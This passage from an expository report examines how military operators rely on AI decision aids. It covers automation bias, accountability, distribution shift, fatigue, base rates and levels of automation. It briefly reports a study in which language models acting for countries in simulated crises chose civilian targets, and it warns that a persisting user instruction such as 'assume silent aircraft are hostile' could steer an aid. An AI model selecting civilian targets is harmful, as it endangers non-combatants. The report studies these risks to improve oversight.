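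The researchers randomly assigned the announcement, but not the feeling of accountability. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check her instruments, in which case making a careless colleague feel accountable might change nothing. Catching a false warning may also make a pilot feel more responsible. The announcement itself made no measurable difference, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 25.

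The pilots may already have felt about as accountable as they could, since they had licences and passengers to think about. Lieutenants already live under military discipline, so another reminder that they are accountable may affect them less than the student experiments suggest. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that instructions do not prevent it.

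Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots sometimes remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. For instance, a pilot who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning might recall other signs of a fire. A colonel who asks the lieutenant what she looked at may get a sincere but wrong answer, so he needs a log of what she opened.

Accountability can also change behaviour without improving the result. Wilkins had 40 people play a computer game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in the player's and partner's individual scores, but not in the combined score. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by León, Chiou and Wilkins, describes a similar 40-person experiment, and its title gives the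 direction of the effect. How much of the difference in Wilkins's experiment came from the promised interview is unclear, because telling people that nobody is recording them may make them try less.

### A warning about errors or a reminder of responsibility

A unit that wants its operators to check an aid's advice more could tell them that the aid makes mistakes, or that they will be held responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared the two messages in a hiring task. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third, and participants could find this out only by opening more detailed pages.

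All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data-protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

In the first task, people who had read the error warning opened an average of 15.2 pages at the most useful level of detail, compared with 8.3 for those who had read only the basic description. People who had read the responsibility notice reported feeling more responsible, but they opened an average of 10.5 of these pages, which was not significantly more than the basic group.

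The extra checking did not lead to significantly better choices. In the first task, the warned group picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants, the responsibility group 4.16 and the basic group 4.10. In the second, the basic group did best, with 4.46. Scores this close to five leave little room for improvement, so a harder task might have shown a benefit. The warned group rated its own decisions at 4.26 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.72 for the basic group. A warning could therefore make a lieutenant more confident without making her more accurate.

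Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the responsibility notice may have failed because it made people responsible for the outcome instead of the process. This is not entirely convincing, since people were also told that they would be asked about their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in a laboratory already expect the researchers to evaluate them, so the notice would add little.

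The experiment gives some reason to prefer a specific warning to a general reminder, although its participants were students choosing marketing managers, a very different setting from an air-defence post. From a warning such as "In trials, this aid called four of six friendly aircraft with broken transponders hostile", the lieutenant learns which labels to doubt. She would not learn this from "You are responsible for this decision".

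### When one answer is easier to defend

An operator may follow or ignore an aid because that choice will be easier to defend, rather than because it is more likely to be right. Following the aid for this reason is defensive reliance, and ignoring it is defensive rejection. Suppose the lieutenant thinks an aircraft is probably a transport, but accepts the "hostile" label because "the system classified it" will sound better at an inquiry than "I had a feeling". She has made a commission error without trusting the aid. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, which discusses military systems, Cummings (2006) warned that accountability could erode if computers weakened users' sense of responsibility. The lieutenant still feels responsible, but her concern about having to justify her decision leads her to the wrong answer.

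This strategy is rational only if observers blame people less for following an aid. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose of a drug or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended the unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

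Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a larger penalty for disagreeing with AI in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. The mistake and its consequence stayed the same, but the share of participants who sided with the patient rose from 50 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed to 73 per cent when the system had found it.

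A lieutenant who rejects a correct label is in a similar position to that radiologist. But the participants in both experiments were members of the public reading short medical cases. A military investigator has more time and may know that the aid often raises false alarms. Both experiments also measured how observers assign blame, not whether doctors change their decisions to avoid it.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked participants to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, and others had to report it on a business loan application, where someone else would review it. Participants then saw a second estimate, from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and could revise their own.

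The researchers measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An owner who begins at $300,000, receives advice of $340,000 and settles on $320,000 has moved halfway toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

Participants who knew nothing about the adviser's accuracy relied on the algorithm more when they had to report the value than when they were deciding whether to sell. In a further experiment, people given the goal of being objective preferred the algorithm to the human more strongly than people given the goal of being accurate. Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that people seem to value algorithms when they want to appear objective. This is close to defensive reliance but does not prove it, because the participants may also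 have believed that the algorithm was better.

A high but imperfect accuracy rate changed the pattern. It increased reliance on the human agent in both situations, but it increased reliance on the algorithm much less when participants had to report the value than when they were deciding whether to sell. Aghazadeh and colleagues' explanation is that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the possibility of error and forgive errors less readily in a machine. A lieutenant who expects an inquiry might therefore read "96 per cent accurate" as a warning that the aid could be wrong in her case. This extrapolates from house prices, and a loan applicant also has a financial reason to prefer the higher estimate.

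Fear of an inquiry is also easy to confuse with fear of the event itself. In one of the experiments in Skitka's report, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. Although they faced no investigation, they were more inclined to shut the reactor down if a mistake could release radiation, even when the less reliable source recommended it. A lieutenant who accepts a doubtful label on an aircraft heading for a fuel depot may likewise be worried about a fire at the depot.

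A unit can separate these motives in an exercise by keeping the threats the same and changing only which decisions it reviews. If lieutenants accept more labels when the colonel reviews only rejections, they are responding to him rather than to the aircraft. In operations, one warning sign is that acceptances rise after a colleague gets into trouble for a rejection, even though the software and the traffic haven't changed. Another is a log in which operators give a careful paragraph of reasons for every rejection but write only "per system" for every acceptance.

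The colonel can remove part of the incentive to agree with the aid by asking the same questions whether an operator accepts or rejects its recommendation. If a rejection requires a written explanation and an acceptance requires only one keystroke, he has made agreement easier even if he never criticises anyone.

### Two standards for the same lieutenant

Suppose the colonel judges the lieutenant on whether the targets she fires at are correct. She then has a reason to use any information that helps, including an electrical-fault report that her procedure does not mention. But if she rejects a correct label and the bomber reaches the depot, the mistake does not count against her because she did not fire. She can protect her record by rejecting every doubtful label, leaving difficult tracks to the neighbouring battery, or telephoning the colonel until the twenty seconds have passed. The colonel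 would see few wrong shots, but more missed attacks and more late calls to his own post.

He could close this loophole by also counting hostile aircraft that she let through, but her record would still depend heavily on luck. Suppose that 98 of every 100 "hostile" labels in her sector are right and that she receives 20 such labels during a tour. A lieutenant who accepts them all unread has a chance of 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67 per cent, of finishing without an error. A careful lieutenant whose checks catch half of the wrong labels, and who never rejects a right one, has a chance of about 82 per cent. Among 100 careless lieutenants, 67 would have perfect records, while 18 of 100 careful ones would have at least one error to explain. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors occur independently.)

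If the colonel instead asks, "Did you make the required checks in the time available?", he can tell these two lieutenants apart after a single shift. He first needs a list of checks that fits the time available. The three checks take 37 seconds in total, so if the lieutenant has only 20, he can require just the radio call. With 30 seconds he can add the flight plan, and with 40 he can require all three, including the question to the neighbouring battery. The lieutenant then knows before her shift what he will ask, and she can meet the standard even when the aid is wrong.

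She can game this standard too. If the clock starts when she opens a track, she can leave a label unopened until 20 seconds remain and have to make only one check instead of three. The clock should therefore start when the label appears. She can also transmit the radio call and accept the label three seconds later, before any pilot could reply, or open the flight plan and close it unread. The times in the log would reveal both. A less obvious sign that she is performing the checks without using them is that she accepts every label in a month, including those that the flight plan contradicted.

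A checklist may also discourage her from using information that is not on it. If the fault report appears at the edge of her screen and she completes the required call and fires anyway, she has passed the colonel's test while ignoring the most important fact available to her. He also needs to ask whether her decision fit what she had seen. Answering that takes judgement, and he should do it before he learns what the aircraft was, because a bad result makes the same reasoning look worse. He should also review ordinary nights, because if he looks only at disasters, his lieutenants will reasonably conclude that he is judging outcomes.

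Outcomes are still useful for judging the procedure. Across 1,000 labels from many lieutenants, accepting every label would produce about 20 errors, and making every check would produce about 10. If lieutenants who make every check still produce about 20, the checks are not working, and stricter compliance will not fix them. The colonel who wrote the checklist and the integrator who chose the data feeds then have to explain why.

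## Listing how the battlefield differs from commercial use

The colonel's review assumed that about 20 of every 1,000 "hostile" labels are wrong. That figure applies only to one sector, one season and one enemy. The error rate can change if snow falls, the enemy builds decoys or a data link fails, and the lieutenant may not find out until she has acted on a wrong label. The unit therefore needs a written description of the conditions of use before design begins.

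### Describing one post

A usable description covers one decision at one post, such as whether to accept or reject a "hostile" label beside the depot. "Military use" is too broad a description. Terrill reports that Maven is now open to the whole Marine Corps, so the same software may serve an analyst in a quiet office and a corporal in a tent with a generator and a weak radio link.

The integrator spends several shifts at the post, including a night shift and one in bad weather. She times each step, notes which data feeds drop out and for how long, and asks the crews what has gone wrong in the past year. For each condition, she writes down the normal value, the worst value on record and where each figure came from. She writes "visibility under 500 metres on 40 nights last winter, from the airfield log" rather than "all weather", which is too vague to use.

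An intelligence officer then reads the list as the enemy would and marks the values the enemy could easily change. The tester compares the list with his data and writes "untested" wherever he has no examples. For each untested condition, the colonel can order a trial, forbid the aid or accept the risk in writing. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) recommend similar criteria based on time, place and context, and say a commander should be able to withdraw an aid when conditions change, much as he already tightens or relaxes rules of engagement.

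Listing the differences is worthless if the integrator copies them from the vendor's brochure. If the aid has already passed a test for every condition on her list, she may have done this.

### An enemy who studies the aid

Customers mostly want a shop's recommendation software to work, but the lieutenant's enemy gains when her decision aid fails. He can search for an appearance that the model gets wrong and then reuse it. In 2022, Ukraine's wooden copies of an American rocket launcher drew at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to the Washington Post.

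Paul Scharre describes a test of a person detector in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers spent six days adjusting the detector to Marines walking around, and then eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, although a human sentry would surely have noticed a moving box. The test was informal and the detector was a prototype, so the result illustrates how people can fool a detector but gives no useful error rate.

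An enemy can also corrupt the data, for example by transmitting false transponder replies. Hiding distorts the data too. Probasco and colleagues point out that some adversaries avoid collection better than others, and that one sensor reporting constantly from a small area can dominate the data. A map built from such reports will show the most symbols where the sensors are, which may not be where the enemy is.

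### Scarce, outdated and secret examples

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Civilian models of shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail for this reason in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Their owners soon had millions of new purchases and journeys to learn from, whereas an air-defence unit may have only a few recordings of a new enemy aircraft, because the enemy hides its rarest equipment.

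In *WILDS* (2021), Koh and colleagues measured how time and place affect a model's accuracy at naming the use of a building or piece of land in satellite images. The model, trained on images taken before 2013, was right about 60 per cent of the time on new images from the same years and about 53 per cent on images from 2016 onwards. On the later images from Africa, it was right about 32 per cent of the time, which an integrator who saw only the 53 per cent average would not have known.

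Maven's reported accuracy also varies with the setting. Its first model identified people, vehicles and buildings in drone video with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after combat trials began in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow. The tests used different imagery and tasks, so they do not show that Maven got worse after 2017, and they predate the version that Marines now use.

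Newer image models make fewer errors in bad weather, at least in simulation. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added artificial snow, fog, blur and other faults to ordinary photographs. This reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard model at the time, from about 76 per cent to about 39 per cent. On the benchmark's error scale, where a model from 2012 scores 100 and lower is better, ResNet-50 scores about 77, while DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, scores about 28. Recognising a dog in a photograph with artificial snow is still much easier than recognising a camouflaged vehicle in real snow.

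Another response is to retrain the model whenever conditions change. Striveworks (2026), which sells software for this, says it delivered retrained models within hours during a US Navy demonstration at sea. Its announcement gives no accuracy figures. Fast retraining may also leave the lieutenant with outdated knowledge of the model's errors.

Secrecy makes shifts harder to detect. The developer may lack clearance for the recordings on which her model failed, and the lieutenant may lack clearance for the test results. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a sonar aid modelled on equipment in service, but withholds the aid's hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons. Operators rejected about a fifth of the aid's correct cues, but without those rates readers cannot tell whether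 that much caution was sensible.

### Lost links and small computers

A military decision aid cannot rely on a connection to a data centre, as a commercial service usually can. On 24 July 2025 a global failure of the Starlink satellite network cut off Ukrainian units along the whole front for about two and a half hours. That failure was accidental, but an enemy with jammers can time a disruption to do more harm. Defense One quotes an official as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A unit that loses its connection to Maven may therefore lose several tools at once, and its newer members may never have used the older systems.

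A weak data link can be more dangerous than a lost one because the crew may not notice that the information is old. Flight plans that stopped updating ten minutes ago look the same on the lieutenant's screen as current ones. The specification has to set how old each feed may become before the screen marks it as stale, and list the tasks the crew must be able to do with no feed at all.

Running the model at the post avoids the need for a network link but limits the model's size. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an offline assistant for the Brazilian Air Force, whose security rules prohibit sending classified images or doctrine over outside networks. The assistant searches manuals for relevant passages and uses a language model to write an answer with references. They tested it on a laptop with eight gigabytes of graphics memory. On ten multiple-choice questions about a target-identification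 manual, it scored eight, the same as four trained analysts, and took 7.1 minutes, compared with their average of 26.5.

This shows that a small computer can handle a narrow task, but no analysts used the assistant, so whether it helps them is untested. Power is also a limit. If a laptop draws 100 watts, it uses 1,200 watt-hours over a twelve-hour shift. Somebody would have to carry six batteries, weighing six kilograms in total, if each one holds 200 watt-hours and weighs a kilogram.

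### Late answers and permanent harm

A shopping site records within seconds whether a customer clicked, but the lieutenant may wait months to learn what an aircraft was. If she rejects a label and the aircraft flies away, she may never know. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) reports that an American strike in Somalia killed up to 22 friendly fighters on 28 September 2016. The US military first described the dead as al-Shabaab militants and corrected this in November, so any model trained on the September report would have learned the wrong answer.

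The strike came before Maven, but the same lack of reliable feedback makes Maven's early use in Somalia hard to judge. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that the system had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Civilian deaths rose, but this does not prove that Maven was the cause, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out more of them. Still, those who claim that Maven improved accuracy have not supplied the evidence needed to support that claim.

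Commercial developers often release a product, watch it fail and repair it. This works when an error can be undone, as when a customer returns the wrong shoes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery misidentified a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A unit has to do most of its learning about such errors in trials.

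### Obedience and turnover

Rank can change what an operator does with correct information. In February 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville was preparing to surface near Hawaii. A petty officer's fire-control computer correctly placed a ship about 4,000 yards away and closing. His captain had just looked through the periscope and reported nothing, so the petty officer changed the ship's distance to about 9,000 yards. The submarine then surfaced under the ship, a Japanese training vessel called the Ehime Maru, and nine people died. A specification should therefore state who else gives an opinion before the operator decides, and whether the operator hears it before forming their own.

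Staff turnover removes knowledge needed to use an aid well. After a year at a depot, a lieutenant may know that the aid mistakes geese for aircraft in October, but a successor who arrives in September may not. American personnel in Afghanistan called the yearly replacement of staff an "annual lobotomy", according to a 2021 report by the US inspector general for the country's reconstruction. The specification should describe the least experienced person who will work a shift alone and the length of the handover, because a design that suits an experienced operator may be too difficult for her replacement.

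### What the conditions do to the operator

Two experiments measured how much people relied on a decision aid after a night without sleep. Neither found that tired people accepted whatever the screen showed.

In the first study, 32 engineering students in Berlin supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Each student worked one session by day and another at night after more than 20 hours awake. The aid was right until late in the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis by day followed it, compared with only one of the 16 who received it at night.

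The tired students had compensated by checking more. They looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent by day. But checking took them an average of 22.7 seconds, up from 19.6, and they responded more slowly to a second task. These times do not transfer directly to the lieutenant, whose work is different. But she has only twenty seconds, so she cannot count on having time for the extra checking.

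For half the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they approved it. These students worked as fast at night as by day while the aid was running, but they had much more trouble at night when they had to go back to manual work. The lieutenant would be in the same position if the link failed at five in the morning.

Smith and colleagues found no comparable increase in caution. They studied 36 active-duty personnel who stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar images of the sea floor, with and without an aid that circled possible threats. When fresh, the operators found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the aid and 78.7 per cent without it, so the aid gave no measurable benefit. Their hit rate with the aid was still 78.3 per cent the next morning. They accepted 27 per cent of the aid's wrong cues at the start and 23 per cent at the end, which was not a clear change.

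Their judgement of their own accuracy did get worse. Their score for how well confidence separated right calls from wrong ones fell from 0.75 to 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the aid declined. However, the most tired sessions always came last, so practice may have masked some of the harm from fatigue. A commander should give a lieutenant's stated confidence a little less weight when she is tired than when she is rested.

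Sleep loss also harms judgement when no aid is involved. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making, study shows* (2009) describes a test of how well 49 West Point cadets could quickly combine several cues, as soldiers do to tell friend from foe. The 28 rested cadets improved on the second day, while the 21 who had stayed awake got slightly worse. *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports a Washington State University finding that sleepless people fail to use feedback as circumstances change. A lieutenant in that state might know the rule for a "hostile" label and still not adjust when the enemy changes tactics. Tired people may also feel more stress than the situation warrants. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, cites an experiment in which tired participants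 reported more stress than rested ones even when the task was not very stressful.

Research on other battlefield conditions has mostly measured performance without an aid:

- **Heat and several stresses together.** Lieberman and colleagues (2005) followed 31 officers from an elite US Army unit through 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept about three hours in total and lost about four kilograms each. The researchers judged the decline in their thinking to be worse than that typical of drunkenness.
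- **Physical load.** Eddy and colleagues (2015) had ten people walk for two hours with and without a 40-kilogram load. With the load, they increasingly responded to sounds that they should have ignored.
- **Fear.** Nieuwenhuys and colleagues (2012) tested 36 police officers in a shooting simulation. When the officers knew that pellets might hit them, they shot more often at suspects who were surrendering.
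- **Divided attention.** Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) did study reliance. People who had to fly a simulator, manage fuel and monitor a consistently reliable automated system missed most of its failures. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all of them.

Noise matters most directly when it masks an alarm or a radio call, and an integrator can test for this at the post. The results on fatigue and divided attention suggest that the integrator should also record how many jobs the lieutenant has and how long the lieutenant has been awake. The Berlin students became more careful partly because they had time to spare.

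### How the number of hostile objects changes an alarm

Suppose a detector has 90 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90 per cent of hostile objects, and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it leaves 95 per cent of the others unflagged. The share of its alarms that are right also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all objects that are hostile:

share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

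The table applies this to 1,000 objects during a raid, when half are hostile, and on a quiet night, when 2 per cent are.

| | Raid: 500 hostile | Quiet night: 20 hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Other objects flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 ÷ 475, or about 95% | 18 ÷ 67, or about 27% |
| Hostile objects missed | 50 | 2 |
| Share of unflagged objects that are hostile | 50 ÷ 525, or about 10% | 2 ÷ 933, or about 0.2% |

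The base rate also affects whether the lieutenant can safely ignore objects the detector doesn't flag. On the quiet night she can largely ignore them, but during the raid one in ten is hostile. A standing order such as "trust the detector" or "verify every alarm" would suit only one of these nights.

A better detector helps less than one might expect. For 90 per cent of its alarms on the quiet night to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.8 per cent, which means cutting its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. Sensitivity and specificity may also fall in snow or among decoys. If they fell to 60 and 90 per cent respectively, only about 11 per cent of the quiet night's alarms would be correct.

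### Civilian work with the same problems

Much of this also applies to hospitals. At the University of Michigan's hospital, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis, and only 12 per cent of those it flagged had it. Doctors also work while tired. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* cites a study of 204 primary care physicians who prescribed more unnecessary or doubtful antibiotics as three-hour sessions went on. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* warns that overload, complexity and fatigue make people in radiology and similar fields less watchful of automation.

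No item on the integrator's list is unique to war. Airline crews also deal with jammed satellite navigation, cockpit hierarchy and irreversible errors. Emergency dispatchers decide within seconds on incomplete and sometimes false information, and banks fight fraudsters who study their software.

Civilian services often have a better chance of finding out what actually happened, though. Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested software in Copenhagen that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of confirmed cases when they received its alerts and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was possible because ambulance crews recorded what was wrong with each patient. An air-defence unit can seldom run such a comparison on real attacks.

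Battlefield conditions also make one another worse. An enemy who builds decoys may also jam the link carrying the data that would have exposed them, and secrecy may then keep the developer from learning that the aid failed. An aid can pass separate tests for snow, jamming and fatigue and still fail when they occur together, so testers need some trials that combine them.

Some military work is closer to commercial work than to the lieutenant's. In most garages, nobody is trying to deceive an aid that predicts when a truck needs a new part, and mechanics soon find out whether the part was worn. Poor records can still make the predictions unreliable. DVIDS's *Dirty Data* (2026) compares reported and expected repair times for the US Army's Bradley fighting vehicle, and nearly 700 entries give about six minutes or less. Civilian mechanics have similar trouble with false alerts, according to Aviation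 Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems*. For such tasks, a proven commercial product may need only modest changes. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025) predicts that the US Army will draw on civilian parallels but will need "substantial contextualization" when it does.

### Adapting a commercial model

Armed forces increasingly start with a general-purpose language model that a company built for the public. They can fine-tune it (train it further on military examples), connect it to military documents, or write standing instructions for it. Scale AI, for example, made Defense Llama by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.

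Giving a model military documents is easier than establishing which military tasks it can perform. A model with access to the air-defence manual may quote the correct procedure for a silent aircraft and still misread the radar picture. Probasco and colleagues worry about products that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to drones through one conversation. An operator who gets good answers to the first few questions will naturally ask others that nobody has tested. The specification should therefore name the tasks the model may perform, and the developer should block or clearly mark the rest.

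In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three unadapted models in 90 simulated crises, where they acted for the countries involved. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models are no longer current, choosing strikes for a country is very different from advising a lieutenant, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how military versions would behave. But the gap between the models suggests that replacing one with another changes the aid's behaviour, even if the screen looks the same. A unit should repeat its tests each time the model is replaced.

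Small adjustments also need control. In the Brazilian system, a user's comment on a bad answer can become a standing instruction for later answers. Dantas and colleagues present this as a practical way to adapt a model without retraining it. During testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists, and the system adopted them. That was harmless, but at an air-defence post, a comment such as "assume silent aircraft are hostile" could remain in force after its author had left the unit. Somebody there would have to approve each instruction and give it an expiry date.

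### The conditions a specification must state

The right-hand column gives invented entries for the lieutenant's post. The colonel should sign the completed list, and the tester should mark each entry "tested" or "untested".

| Condition | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and time | The exact choice, and the shortest time for it | Accept or reject a "hostile" label in 20 seconds |
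| Base rate | The share of hostile objects on quiet and busy days | 2 per cent on most nights, 50 per cent in a raid |
| Deception | Known decoys, false signals and ways to corrupt each feed | False transponder replies, twice last year |
| Weather and terrain | The normal and worst values, with their source | Snow on 40 nights, from the airfield log |
| Age of examples | The dates and places of the training and test data | Desert recordings, none newer than 18 months |
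| Communications | The length of outages, the age limit for each feed and the tasks that must continue offline | Outages of up to three hours; flight plans stale after two minutes |
| Power, weight and computing | The supply, the load that people carry and the largest model the hardware can run | One generator, four hours of battery, one laptop |
| Classification | Who may see the data, the test results and the failures | Lieutenant cleared for the summary of known errors |
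| Feedback | When and how the crew learns the truth, and how often it never does | Six weeks after a shot; never for half of rejected labels |
| Harm | The worst result of each error, and the last moment to reverse it | Transport or depot lost; no recall after launch |
| Rank | Who may influence or overrule the operator, and when | Colonel may call before the decision |
| Turnover | The least experienced lone user, and the length of handover | Four months' service, two-day handover |
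| Operator's state | Hours awake, heat, noise, danger, physical load and other tasks | Up to 20 hours awake, two radios, 38°C in the cabin |
| Model changes | Who may alter the model or its instructions, and which tests follow | Integrator only; repeat the snow and transponder trials |
| Limits of use | The values at which the crew stops using the aid, and the date of the next review | Stop if the radar feed fails; review in 90 days |

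## Dividing the work between operator and machine

After the colonel signs the list of conditions, the integrator has to decide how much of the decision-making the software should do. A program that draws a clear map and one that picks the target both help the operator, but they fail in different ways.

An air battle manager's job has more steps than the lieutenant's, so the choice is easier to see there. Battle managers watch a radar picture and direct fighters by radio, and many of them are lieutenants or captains. In a second invented case, a captain has two pairs of fighters in the air when an unidentified aircraft turns towards an airfield. The northern pair could reach it in five minutes and has 30 minutes of fuel. The southern pair would need nine minutes and has 70 minutes of fuel. She has two minutes to decide which pair to send.

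### Four stages and ten levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. It splits a task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. For the captain, this means noticing the turn, working out where the aircraft is going and which fighters can reach it, choosing a pair, and sending the order. The designer can set a different degree of automation for each stage, so the software might detect the turn automatically but leave the choice of pair entirely to the captain.

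For the last two stages, designers often use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 2 the software lists every option, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it also carries out the suggestion if the person approves. The lieutenant works at this level if her keystroke fires the battery. At level 6 the software acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 matters a great deal for accountability, because at level 6 the action goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

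To choose a setting, the designer first estimates its effect on workload, complacency, manual skill and situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The next step is to consider how reliable the software is and how much harm a wrong action would do. Improving one of these can worsen another. Software that does all the fuel calculations saves the captain work every night, but after a year she may be slow to do them herself when it fails.

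### What to ask an experienced operator

The integrator needs to know what the captain's work consists of before dividing it. A written procedure lists actions, such as "assign fighters to the track", but seldom explains how a good battle manager decides which fighters to assign. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out how people make such decisions. In one of these, the critical decision method (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989), an analyst asks an experienced operator about a difficult incident in which the operator's judgement affected the outcome.

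The analyst and the operator go over the incident several times. The operator first tells the story without interruption. They then draw a timeline and mark each point at which the operator could have done something else. At each point the analyst asks what the operator saw or heard, what she expected to happen next, which other actions she considered, and what a newcomer would have missed. Finally, the analyst changes a fact and asks whether the operator would have decided differently.

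Suppose a veteran battle manager describes a night when she sent the more distant of two pairs of fighters to meet an intruder. She chose that pair because the nearer one was short of fuel, though she says newcomers look at distance first. Her screen showed that the nearer pair had 30 minutes of fuel, but she estimated that it needed 35: five to reach the intruder, ten to identify and perhaps fight it, and 20 to fly to the tanker aircraft to refuel. The distant pair needed nine minutes to reach the intruder and, with the same allowances for the rest, would use 39 of its 70 minutes.

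The analyst writes: "For each pair, calculate the fuel left on reaching the tanker, and show 'unknown' if the tanker's position is more than two minutes old." A tester can check this requirement, and its second half covers a case the veteran mentioned only when the analyst asked what would have changed her mind. "Show the fuel" would be a useless requirement, since the old screen already did that.

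The method depends on memory, and experienced people often cannot describe judgements that have become automatic. They may also make events sound more orderly than they were, because they know the outcome. The analyst should therefore interview several people, compare their accounts with recordings and watch some ordinary shifts. She should also talk to newcomers, because a veteran may not remember what was hard at first.

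Interviews may also show that a planned feature doesn't fit the work. Klein studied fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options side by side. They usually thought of one workable action, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they foresaw a problem. If experienced battle managers work the same way, a ranked list of ten options would interrupt them. A new captain, who has fewer past cases to draw on, might still find the list useful.

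The analyst can then propose a division for the captain's post:

| Stage | The captain's work | The software's share | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Spot an aircraft that changes course | Flag every turn towards a defended site, and keep all other aircraft visible | Attention lapses over a long shift, and nobody plans for a threat they have not seen |
| Understanding | Work out arrival times and fuel | Calculate both for each pair and mark missing data | People make mistakes in arithmetic under pressure, and she can check a sum quickly |
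| Choosing | Pick a pair and accept the gap it leaves elsewhere | Offer up to three pairings, with the main drawback of each | The best choice depends on her commander's intent and on facts outside the data |
| Acting | Order the pair to go | Prepare the message but leave her to send it | Sending it herself gives her a last chance to stop, and the pilots can object |

### Evidence, several options or one recommendation

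The entry for choosing is the hardest to settle. The software could show the captain only organised evidence, here each pair's arrival time and fuel margin. It could rank several options, such as the southern pair, the northern pair or both. Or it could recommend one option, the southern pair.

Organised evidence works well with two pairs and one intruder, because she can compare four numbers at a glance. But with six pairs and six intruders, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to send one pair to each, and she cannot compare them all in two minutes. A ranked list would give her fewer options to compare and show what she would give up by choosing an alternative. A single recommendation takes the least time to read, but if she doubts it, she has to think of an alternative herself.

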